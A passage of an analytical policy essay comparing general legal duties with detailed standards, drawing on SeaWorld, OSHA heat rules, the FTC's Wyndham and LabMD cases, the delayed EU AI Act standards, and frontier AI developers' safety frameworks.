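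Brancheau's death established the first and third elements. SeaWorld disputed the other two before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The court ruled 2–1 against the company in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014).

On whether the hazard was recognized, SeaWorld argued that its training had controlled the risk. Trainers rewarded the whales for good behaviour and learned to spot signs of aggression. But Tilikum had killed a trainer at a Canadian park in 1991, and SeaWorld did not let its staff swim with him. In 2006 another whale had repeatedly pulled a trainer underwater for about ten minutes. The company's incident reports described whales that had attacked without warning or ignored signals to stop. The majority concluded that SeaWorld knew its precautions were inadequate.

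SeaWorld's own safety records therefore helped prove the case against it. If it had kept no incident reports, OSHA would have had to rely more on what the rest of the industry knew. This gives lawyers a reason to advise a cautious company to write less down, unless another law requires the records.

SeaWorld had already begun keeping trainers behind a barrier or at a minimum distance from Tilikum, and had stopped all swimming with killer whales after Brancheau's death. It could feasibly give trainers similar protection from its other whales, so the D.C. Circuit did not require OSHA to specify exactly how.

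SeaWorld also argued that it had lacked fair notice. The Constitution requires a law to give people reasonable warning of what it prohibits before the government punishes them. The majority answered that SeaWorld could have anticipated being required to take measures it had itself adopted after earlier incidents.

The lack of a specific standard may have helped reduce SeaWorld's fine. The administrative judge noted its absence and found no evidence that the company knew it was breaking the law or was indifferent to safety. The judge reduced the violation from "willful" to "serious" and the fine to $7,000. That was a trivial sum for SeaWorld, but the company also had to keep its trainers at a safe distance during shows.

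### Kavanaugh's dissent

SeaWorld's lawyer, Eugene Scalia, argued that OSHA could not use the clause to "force a company to change the very product it offers the public" (Insurance Journal, 2014). Judge Brett Kavanaugh agreed. He relied on the commission's 1986 decision about Pelron, a chemical manufacturer, which said that the normal activities of a dangerous industry could not count as a recognised hazard, because an employer could then never comply.

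Kavanaugh thought close contact with whales was part of SeaWorld's show, just as tackling is part of American football. The Labor Department had said it had no power to ban tackling, and he thought it had no good explanation for treating whales differently. He also found it implausible that Congress in 1970 had given the department power over sport and entertainment without saying so.

The majority read the Pelron decision as applying only to hazards that nobody could prevent. SeaWorld's shows had continued without the close contact, which is strong evidence that the contact was not essential. The majority's answer to the football comparison was weaker. It said mainly that SeaWorld had raised the comparison too late, which does not settle how far a safety regulator can go in changing a product.

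In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a Supreme Court majority that included Justice Kavanaugh held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political significance. An agency that used an old general duty to stop a company from releasing an AI model would probably face the objection that Congress had not clearly given it that power.

### Heat and the missing standard

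OSHA also relies on the clause to protect workers from heat. The agency counted 1,042 heat-related deaths between 1992 and 2022, about 34 a year, according to Inside Climate News' *OSHA proposed heat protections for workers* (2026). Heat affects some 32 million outdoor workers, far more than work with killer whales, so Kaplow's reasoning favours writing a detailed rule once.

Without one, OSHA has issued nearly 350 heat citations since 1986, according to National Law Review's *Still Hot in Here* (2026), or fewer than ten a year. A special enforcement programme begun in April 2022 greatly increased the number of inspections. National Law Review's *OSHA’s Heat Program to Expire While Heat Standard Stalls* (2026) gives the results up to December 2024:

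| Action | Number | Per 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-related inspections | about 7,000 | 100 |
| Hazard alert letters, which warn an employer but carry no fine | 1,392 | 20 |
| Citations under the general duty clause | 60 | fewer than 1 |

Many of the workplaces may have been safe, but the burden of proof probably matters too. No federal limit defines when heat becomes dangerous, so OSHA has to show that the conditions and the work at a particular site created a serious hazard, which is easier after a death. In 2023 a 28-year-old farmworker collapsed and died in Florida a day after arriving from Mexico. OSHA found that his employer had not provided enough water, rest and shade, and the employer eventually paid a fine of between $15,000 and $30,000.

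OSHA began work on a heat standard in 2021 and proposed one in August 2024. Employers would have to provide water and places to cool down when the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, reached 80°F (27°C). At 90°F (32°C), they would also have to give workers a 15-minute break at least every two hours. An inspector could check most of this with a weather record and a timesheet. The proposal drew more than 47,000 comments. Heidingsfelder (2026) reported in *Latest On OSHA's Heat Standard* that rewriting the proposal could take years.

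The enforcement programme expired on 8 April 2026. OSHA replaced it two days later with a five-year version, according to National Law Review's *OSHA Revives National Emphasis Program for Heat-Related Illness* (2026). Inspectors now have guidance on recording the weather in a citation and an 11-point checklist for judging an employer's heat precautions. The checklist partly serves as a technical standard, but it does not bind employers, and OSHA still has to prove all four elements.

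In August 2026 OSHA said it intended to publish a revised proposal by the end of the year and a final standard by October 2027, but neither date is binding. Congress might also block the rule before OSHA finishes it, as Garza (2026) reported in *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can*. A general duty to fall back on may make such delays easier to tolerate. New Zealand's mining regulations were late partly because some people thought the general duty was working well enough.

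### Wyndham and fair notice

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". When Congress passed the original Act in 1914, it chose not to list unfair business methods. A Senate committee reasoned that if it wrote 20 of them into the law, businesses could invent others. Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in 1938 to protect consumers, and narrowed it in 1994. The FTC can now call a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

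In 2005 the FTC began using this provision against companies that failed to protect customers' data. It had brought more than 50 data-security cases by August 2015, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015). Most companies settled, so courts had little chance to decide whether the law was clear enough.

The hotel company Wyndham fought the FTC's case against it. The FTC alleged that hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, taking payment card details from more than 619,000 customers and causing at least $10.6 million in fraud. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's developer. The allegations appear in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia.

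Wyndham argued that the FTC had to tell companies with "ascertainable certainty" which security practices it required. The Third Circuit held that this demanding test applies when judges defer to an agency's interpretation of the law. Because Wyndham had insisted that no FTC interpretation deserved deference, the judges would interpret the Act themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the Act meant. A company has fair notice of a civil law that regulates business if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

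Wyndham was a clear case. The FTC accused it of having no firewall at critical points in its network, which is easier to judge than whether a firewall was strong enough. Once hackers had broken in twice, the judges thought, the company should have found the risk of losing in court "painfully clear". In 2007 the FTC had published a guide recommending many of the precautions that Wyndham allegedly lacked, and a 2006 complaint against a payment processor had listed similar failures. The guide was not binding, but it helped show that Wyndham could have foreseen that its security might be found inadequate.

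The judges did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law, and the company settled in December 2015. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Courts now have to interpret open-ended duties themselves in more cases, so the easier test for fair notice may apply more often.

### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

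LabMD was a small company that tested patients' samples for cancer. Someone had installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on its billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a file containing the personal information of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data-security firm, downloaded the file, tried to sell LabMD its services and later arranged for the FTC to receive a copy.

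An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint against LabMD because the agency had not proved that consumers had suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial injury. The FTC's commissioners overruled the judge and ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, struck down the order in 2018 in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*. It assumed that LabMD's poor security had been unfair and considered only whether the order was enforceable. The judges imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD had left out some precaution, *x*. An expert for the FTC would testify that a reasonable programme needed *x*, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD would disagree. The order contained no standard for deciding who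 was right, so the FTC could not prove a violation by the clear and convincing evidence that contempt of court requires. If the judge ordered LabMD to adopt *x* anyway, the FTC could come back to demand *y* and then *z*, and the court would end up helping to run the company.

The Eleventh Circuit also described an order that would have worked, in which the FTC told LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. LabMD could have done this, and an inspector could have checked whether it had.

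Wyndham and LabMD are compatible because Wyndham concerned a general duty and LabMD concerned an order. A general duty has to cover companies and technologies that its drafters cannot foresee, so courts tolerate some uncertainty about its limits. An order applies to one company after the regulator has investigated it, and by then the regulator should know what it wants changed. Orders also need to be clearer because the FTC can seek penalties for violating one, whereas it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. Even when the general duty is clear enough for the FTC to sue, the company may therefore face no penalty unless the agency can also write an order clear enough to follow.

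The Eleventh Circuit's argument has a weakness, because courts often choose between experts when they decide whether a doctor or an engineer was negligent, and LabMD's outside assessors could have supplied evidence of what was reasonable. The ruling still put the enforceability of most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements in doubt, because they used similar wording, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018). The FTC has since put more specific requirements into its orders.

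| Question | OSHA's general duty clause | FTC data-security cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail? | OSHA, if it issues a standard; otherwise OSHA and judges, case by case | The FTC and courts, case by case |
| By when? | No general deadline | No deadline |
| What applies in the meantime? | The general duty | The ban on unfair practices |
| What force does the detail have? | Standards bind; checklists do not | Guides help show fair notice; orders bind if they are specific |
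| Who checks? | OSHA inspectors | FTC investigators, often after a breach |

### Applying this approach to frontier AI

Case-by-case enforcement needs an established practice to compare the firm's conduct against. OSHA could point to SeaWorld's precautions with Tilikum, and the FTC to the ordinary use of firewalls. Frontier AI has such practices only in part. Developers' safety frameworks list the dangers they test for, which would help prove that the developers recognise a hazard. But developers disagree about safeguards and can revise their frameworks, so it would be harder to show that any prudent developer would have adopted a particular safeguard. Protecting a model from theft is easier to judge, because other industries already know how to restrict access to valuable files.

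A regulator also usually needs harm to have occurred before it can enforce a general duty. Both American laws cover harm that is only likely, and OSHA inspects for heat before anyone collapses. But SeaWorld's case followed a death, and the two data-security cases followed the exposure of personal information. If an AI product exposes customers' data, the FTC can proceed much as it did against Wyndham. It would be far harder to prove in advance that a model was likely to help someone cause an epidemic, and waiting for the epidemic would defeat the purpose of the duty.

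Of the conditions for enforcing a general duty, frontier AI is furthest from having a regulator that can propose a remedy. It is easy to see how a barrier between a trainer and a whale reduces the danger. An order telling an AI developer to maintain "reasonable safeguards against misuse" would be too vague to enforce, like the order in LabMD. An order requiring two employees to approve every copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would be specific enough. To write an equally clear order about dangerous capabilities, officials would need access to the model and enough expertise to know which safeguards work on it.

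The existing duties are also a poor fit for AI accidents, because OSHA's clause protects a company's own employees and the FTC's provision protects consumers, while a serious accident could harm people who are neither. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care, but the governor vetoed it.

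## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules and their delayed standards

EU lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards to follow from the day the AI Act's duties began, whereas OSHA and the FTC had to argue with one company at a time about what a general duty required. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. By that day the standards bodies had published one standard, and the EU had just postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

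An AI system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes screening job applicants, scoring credit and several kinds of police work. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment. Breaking the high-risk rules could cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

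### How the presumption of conformity works

Since 1985 EU legislators have usually limited product safety laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. For AI, the harmonised standards are drafted by JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The Commission checks that a finished standard matches the law before citing it. Following the standard gives no presumption of conformity until the citation appears.

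Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a cited standard specifies which events such software must record. If the company records those events, it is presumed to meet the Act's logging requirement. According to the European Commission, this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, so an inspector who thinks the logs are inadequate has to show why. If the company designs its own logs, it has to prove that they meet the requirement.

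The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and an annex to each citation matches the standard's clauses to the Act. Following a standard on logging, for example, would not create a presumption that a company's software treats women fairly. A government or the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

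Standards can also determine who assesses a system before it goes on sale. For hiring, credit and most other Annex III purposes, companies assess their own systems whether or not a standard exists. A company that sells facial recognition may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's equivalent. Otherwise it must pay a notified body, a government-approved outside assessor. Some manufacturers of ordinary products can also avoid an outside assessment by following standards, but if the product contains high-risk AI, they must also apply standards that cover all the AI requirements. Missing standards are therefore a bigger problem for these manufacturers than for companies that sell hiring software.

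### From "acceptable" risk to a test

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems, and most of them contain an open-ended term.

| Article | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Remaining risks that the developer judges "acceptable" | How much risk is acceptable |
| 10 | Data with "appropriate statistical properties" | Which properties, and what values |
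| 13 | Enough transparency for users to interpret the output | How much explanation is enough |
| 14 | A design that people can "effectively" oversee | How closely a person must review each decision |
| 15 | An "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | What error rate is too high |

In established industries, risk standards give manufacturers a procedure for applying words like "acceptable". *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes how a manufacturer rates each hazard by severity and likelihood and plots it on a grid. In the paper's example, "significant" severity means serious injury, permanent impairment or death. The manufacturer's policy determines which squares of the grid are acceptable and which need further safeguards.

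JTC 21 is drafting a risk management standard for AI that has to cover harm to fundamental rights as well as injuries. It is not obvious where an unfair job rejection belongs on a risk grid. Pouget and Zuhdi found that under existing risk standards, companies must set their own criteria for acceptable risk but get little help choosing them. They suggest that a consistent 20% gap between protected groups' scores in job evaluations could require further investigation.

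Even that number would not be enough for a test. Suppose an inspector runs 2,000 comparable applications through the hiring software, and men score 60 on average while women score 50. The gap is 17% of the men's score but 20% of the women's, so the software passes or fails depending on which score the inspector divides by. A usable standard would have to specify the divisor, how to select the applications, and how many to run.

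According to the checklist the Commission uses to review standards, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible. Pouget and Zuhdi point to an earlier EU specification for medical tests that detect HIV or the virus that causes Covid-19. It sets the number of experiments, who performs them, what they measure and what score the test must reach.

The people drafting the AI standards are reluctant to set such thresholds for fundamental rights because they feel they lack the expertise and authority. If they leave the threshold to each company, an inspector can check that the company chose and applied one, but the company could choose a lenient threshold and still follow the standard.

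### The missed deadlines

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, due in April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request, with a new deadline of August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first standard, EN 18286; the postponement becomes law |
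| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for AI in regulated products |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, records that CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines in 2025. That October, the two organisations' technical boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. Normally, a draft goes out for public comment in an "enquiry", the committee revises it, and the national members then hold a formal vote. Under the boards' emergency measures, a draft that does well in the enquiry can be published without the formal vote.

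According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, if the committee skips the vote, it will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next edition, and will start work on that edition immediately after the first is published. A company could therefore have to follow a first edition with faults that commenters had already pointed out, then change its procedures when the next one appeared. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

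In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and at the latest in December 2027 or August 2028. Legislators dropped that condition and made the latest dates the fixed start dates. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would otherwise have applied.

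### What EN 18286 covers and what is still missing

EN 18286 describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires of companies that provide high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. The standard seems to have gone through a formal vote after all, because iTeh's catalogue entry for it, *Artificial intelligence*, lists one that closed on 11 June 2026.

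The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert reports that the standard became applicable under the AI Act on 14 October 2026, and gives as its source the decision's entry in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Parliament's research service also counts it as the first harmonised standard under the Act.

An auditor could use EN 18286 to check whether the company with the hiring software has a written procedure for testing each new version and records that staff followed it. But the software can still perform poorly in a well-documented test, and the auditor would need another standard to decide whether its error rate was appropriate.

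The Commission requested standards in ten areas. By 21 October 2026 the following nine still had no published harmonised standard:

- risk management
- quality and governance of data
- logging
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment

EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If CEN and CENELEC published the remaining standards at the end of 2026 and the Commission worked at the same speed, companies would have about eight months to apply them before the first duties began. That is little time for a company that has to retest its software, and it leaves little room for another delay.

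The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards that would let a manufacturer meet the AI Act and older product laws together. These are supposed to build on the AI standards that the committee has not finished. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models, which have separate duties and a code of practice.

### Why the work was slow

Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, attributed the delay to the complexity of the standards and the organisations' limited resources and time, in a newsletter published after the deadline had slipped (adamleonsmith). JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and it has to reach consensus. The Commission also asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art, so the committee had to devise good practice as well as write it down.

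The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and judged it unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it defines "risk" differently. ISO's management standards broadly treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The Commission's research centre had earlier assessed eight promising AI standards, and Pouget and Zuhdi report that it rated the maturity and detail of all of them as middling or poor.

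Machine learning also makes precise standards harder to write. Engineers can check ordinary software component by component, but they mostly have to test a machine-learning system as a whole, and good test results may not carry over to new situations.

In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. These were basic problems to find so close to the deadline. The committee had started work from a request that the Commission issued more than a year before legislators finished the Act, which probably made the work harder.

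The original timetable was probably never realistic. It allowed 23 months to write standards in ten areas, while the EU's reference documents on industrial pollution, which describe equipment that factories already use, have often taken five years each. Smith notes that the revision of a European cement standard has been under way for over a decade, and that AI might be harder to standardise than cement.

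### Whether postponing the duties was right

Companies had good reasons to ask for more time. Without standards, they would have had to demonstrate compliance in other ways, which Smith describes as more complex and costly. His example is the European cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments until the standards were ready in 2025.

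Outside assessors might not have been available under the AI Act either. Governments were late in setting up the authorities and assessment systems that the Act requires, and the European Parliament and Council cited this, along with the missing standards, as a reason for the delay. The Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft for consultation until 19 May, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. Some companies could not be sure whether the duties applied to them or how to meet them.

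A company selling hiring software may have 20 employees, and many companies would have had to interpret the same seven articles separately. The argument that frontier developers are few and rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty therefore does not apply here. Kaplow's reasoning favors writing the detail once for all of these companies.

The duties were still legally complete, because harmonised standards are voluntary and nothing in Articles 9 to 15 made the duties depend on them. British employers have to work out what is reasonably practicable even when no code exists, and the Third Circuit held that Wyndham had fair notice without a binding standard on data security. An inspector would also not need a technical standard to see some failures under the AI Act, such as a company never having checked whether its hiring software scored women lower than men.

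Postponement also rewards companies that wait. A company that spent money preparing for August 2026 now competes for at least 16 months with rivals that did not. The later dates also widen an exemption, because the high-risk duties generally do not apply to a model of AI system that was on the market before the duties started. A company that first sells its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version after 2 December without meeting the duties. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Software that is updated often may therefore lose it soon, but the rule also gives developers a reason to put off improvements.

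European discrimination, data protection and product safety laws still apply to AI systems, but they do not fully make up for the exemption and the delay. A rejected applicant can sue for discrimination, for example, but until the high-risk duties begin, the AI Act does not require the developer to keep the test results and logs that might help her prove her case.

The Omnibus gave all Annex III systems the same extra time, although the EU could have treated the two groups of companies differently. For hiring and credit software, where companies assess themselves, the duties could have started on time, with inspectors at first pursuing only obvious failures. Facial recognition companies had a stronger case for delay because they might have found no standard to follow and no assessor to hire.

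Setting fixed dates was still an improvement on the Commission's proposal. If finishing the standards had triggered the duties, a company with experts on the drafting committee would have had a reason to slow the work down. Now the duties start on the set dates whether or not the standards are ready. But companies may doubt that, because legislators have already moved a fixed date once.

| Question | AI Act before the Omnibus | AI Act after the Omnibus |
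|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail? | CEN and CENELEC, with the Commission as a fallback | The same |
| By when? | April 2025, then August 2025 | No date in the law; CEN and CENELEC aimed for late 2026 |
| What applies in the meantime? | The high-risk duties from August 2026, with or without standards | Other laws; then the high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028, with or without standards |
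| What force does the detail have? | Presumption of conformity once the Commission cites a standard | The same |
| Who checks? | Companies themselves, outside assessors for some systems, and national authorities | The same, with a larger role for the Commission's AI Office |

### The Commission's power to write the detail itself

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications". It can also do so if a standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. A company that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a standard. Unlike with a standard, a company that does not follow a common specification must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

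The standards bodies missed their deadlines, but the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to use its power to adopt common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21, because standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and other groups. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate. Guidance could be quicker to write, but it would not give companies a presumption of conformity.

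Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own specifications but does not require it to, and sets no deadline for deciding. American law was stricter with the EPA. If the agency missed a deadline, state agencies had to set limits plant by plant. The Commission would also have needed more staff, since reviewing the drafts took about a dozen officials and writing specifications for ten areas would have been a much larger job.

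Pouget and Zuhdi recommended that the Commission consider guidelines or common specifications for assessing risks to fundamental rights, and work with civil society on the thresholds. The standards experts felt least entitled to do this part of the job. The Commission could have started with a specification for hiring software alone, with a defined test for gaps between men's and women's scores. This would have given one industry a clear rule while the committee worked on the rest.

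### Private drafters and fundamental rights

ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, and the campaign group European Digital Rights argue that decisions with severe implications for people's rights "need to remain within the remit of the democratic process". Most people would accept an engineer's judgement about acceptable risk in a standard for ladder strength, but they have less reason to accept an engineer's view of how much discrimination is tolerable.

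The public cannot easily find out who is making these decisions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that big technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that neither its members' affiliations nor its minutes were public. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the standards bodies would have to make discretionary choices about the right level of safety and rights protection, as well as technical choices.

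The Commission replied that its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers, and that trade union, consumer, environmental and small-business organisations follow the work. It funds these organisations, and the small-business one chairs the working group on risk management. The Commission also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. An "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, so this figure does not settle the complaint. The Commission said it had no official statistics, and that the only affiliation it could see on the committee's platform was the national body that had appointed each expert.

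The emergency measures of October 2025 made it more important who drafts the standards, because they gave a small group the job of finishing six drafts. CEN and CENELEC say the working groups will still see each draft and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. But the group settles the wording before others comment, and if the committee skips the vote, those comments can change only the next edition.

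### The courts treat harmonised standards as law

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has made it harder to regard these standards as private documents. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) began when an Irish builder bought crushed rock that swelled and damaged a building. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such rock, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it. The Court of Justice ruled that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. It based this on the Commission's role in requesting standards, monitoring the work and publishing the references.

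*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began when two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly because the standards bodies hold the copyright and sell copies. The Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, since people must be able to read the law.

EN 18286 has therefore been part of EU law since its citation, so the Court of Justice can interpret it and the Commission has to disclose it on request. But the Commission reads the second ruling narrowly. It argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. On that reading, a rejected job applicant could one day read the standard for hiring software but could not find out who had argued for a lenient threshold.

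The Ombudsman was not satisfied, and in April 2026 she asked for a meeting to establish whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). In November she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her recommendations are not binding on the Commission.

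## AI companies' own safety frameworks

Companies share the drafting of the EU's high-risk standards with academics, public authorities and campaigners. But for the most serious dangers of frontier models, such as help with building a biological weapon, developers wrote the first rules themselves. Their safety frameworks mostly take an if-then form. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, and companies often left the safeguards for later. Laws in the EU and some American states now require such frameworks.

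### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the same safety commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, and explain how the company chose them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

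The company making that last promise also sets the threshold, chooses the safeguards and judges whether they work, so the promise is less absolute than it sounds. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and home governments should contribute "as appropriate". The commitments contain no numbers and no penalty. A company may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

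At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds over the following months, according to the UK government. Companies therefore had to start writing their safety frameworks before those thresholds existed.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) records that only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic had published frameworks by September 2024. The Midas Project, an American watchdog, graded the 16 original signatories just after the February deadline. Ten had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment, and six of those got an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

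Four more companies later joined the original 16 signatories. Eight of the 20 still had no framework in late 2025, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

### How specific the thresholds are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The scores are less informative than the framework wording the researchers collected. They rate the companies' documents rather than their conduct, and the researchers call their benchmark aspirational. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

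| Company | What its framework specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | How likely such harm may be |
| xAI | A limit of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse | How much risk of losing control of a model is tolerable |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels that bring a "heightened risk of severe harm" | What "heightened" and "severe" mean |
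| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes that it must prevent | What counts as reducing a risk to "moderate levels" |

None of the 12 frameworks combines severity with probability, as Britain's safety regulator did for the chemical plant. Most describe dangerous capabilities in phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which means significant extra help for an attacker. None sets a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions).

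Companies have also removed specific thresholds. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included thresholds for cyberattacks. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded them in cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

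Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's revisions. The old thresholds may have been badly chosen, and a company can tighten its internal practice while publishing less. But the Seoul commitments asked companies to explain such changes so that outsiders would not have to guess the reasons.

### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The policy sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models that existed then, and ASL-3 covered the next level of risk. Anthropic defined both and committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It compared this process to "building the airplane while flying it", and thought that safety measures written further ahead would almost certainly not hold up.

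On paper, this deferral was well designed. The deadline depended on an event, so it would arrive sooner if the technology advanced faster, and there was a fallback rule. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it would pause scaling its models or delay their release whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. It also advised other developers to delay training and products if they missed their deadlines. The EU attached no comparable consequence to the absence of standards for high-risk AI.

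The company could amend all of this, however, and did so several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Version 1.0 defines ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promises ASL-4 |
| October 2024 | Version 2.0 takes effect; Anthropic publishes non-binding plans for ASL-3 safeguards |
| March 2025 | Version 2.1 revises the capability thresholds that would require more than ASL-3 |
| May 2025 | Version 2.2 narrows the ASL-3 security standard; Anthropic activates ASL-3 |
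| February 2026 | Version 3.0 replaces the policy |

In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reported how well it had followed the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and other tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility, so it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It said that longer intervals would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. That may be true, but a regulated firm could not have extended its own deadline after missing it.

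The May 2025 revision, version 2.2, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of a model's weights. The standard had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor and recorded it publicly, but made it just before activating ASL-3 that same month.

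ASL-3 still changed what Anthropic did. To meet the standard, the company developed classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that it built stronger safeguards because of the policy and that other companies have since adopted similar ones. This is the company's own account, but the safeguards exist, and no law required them at the time.

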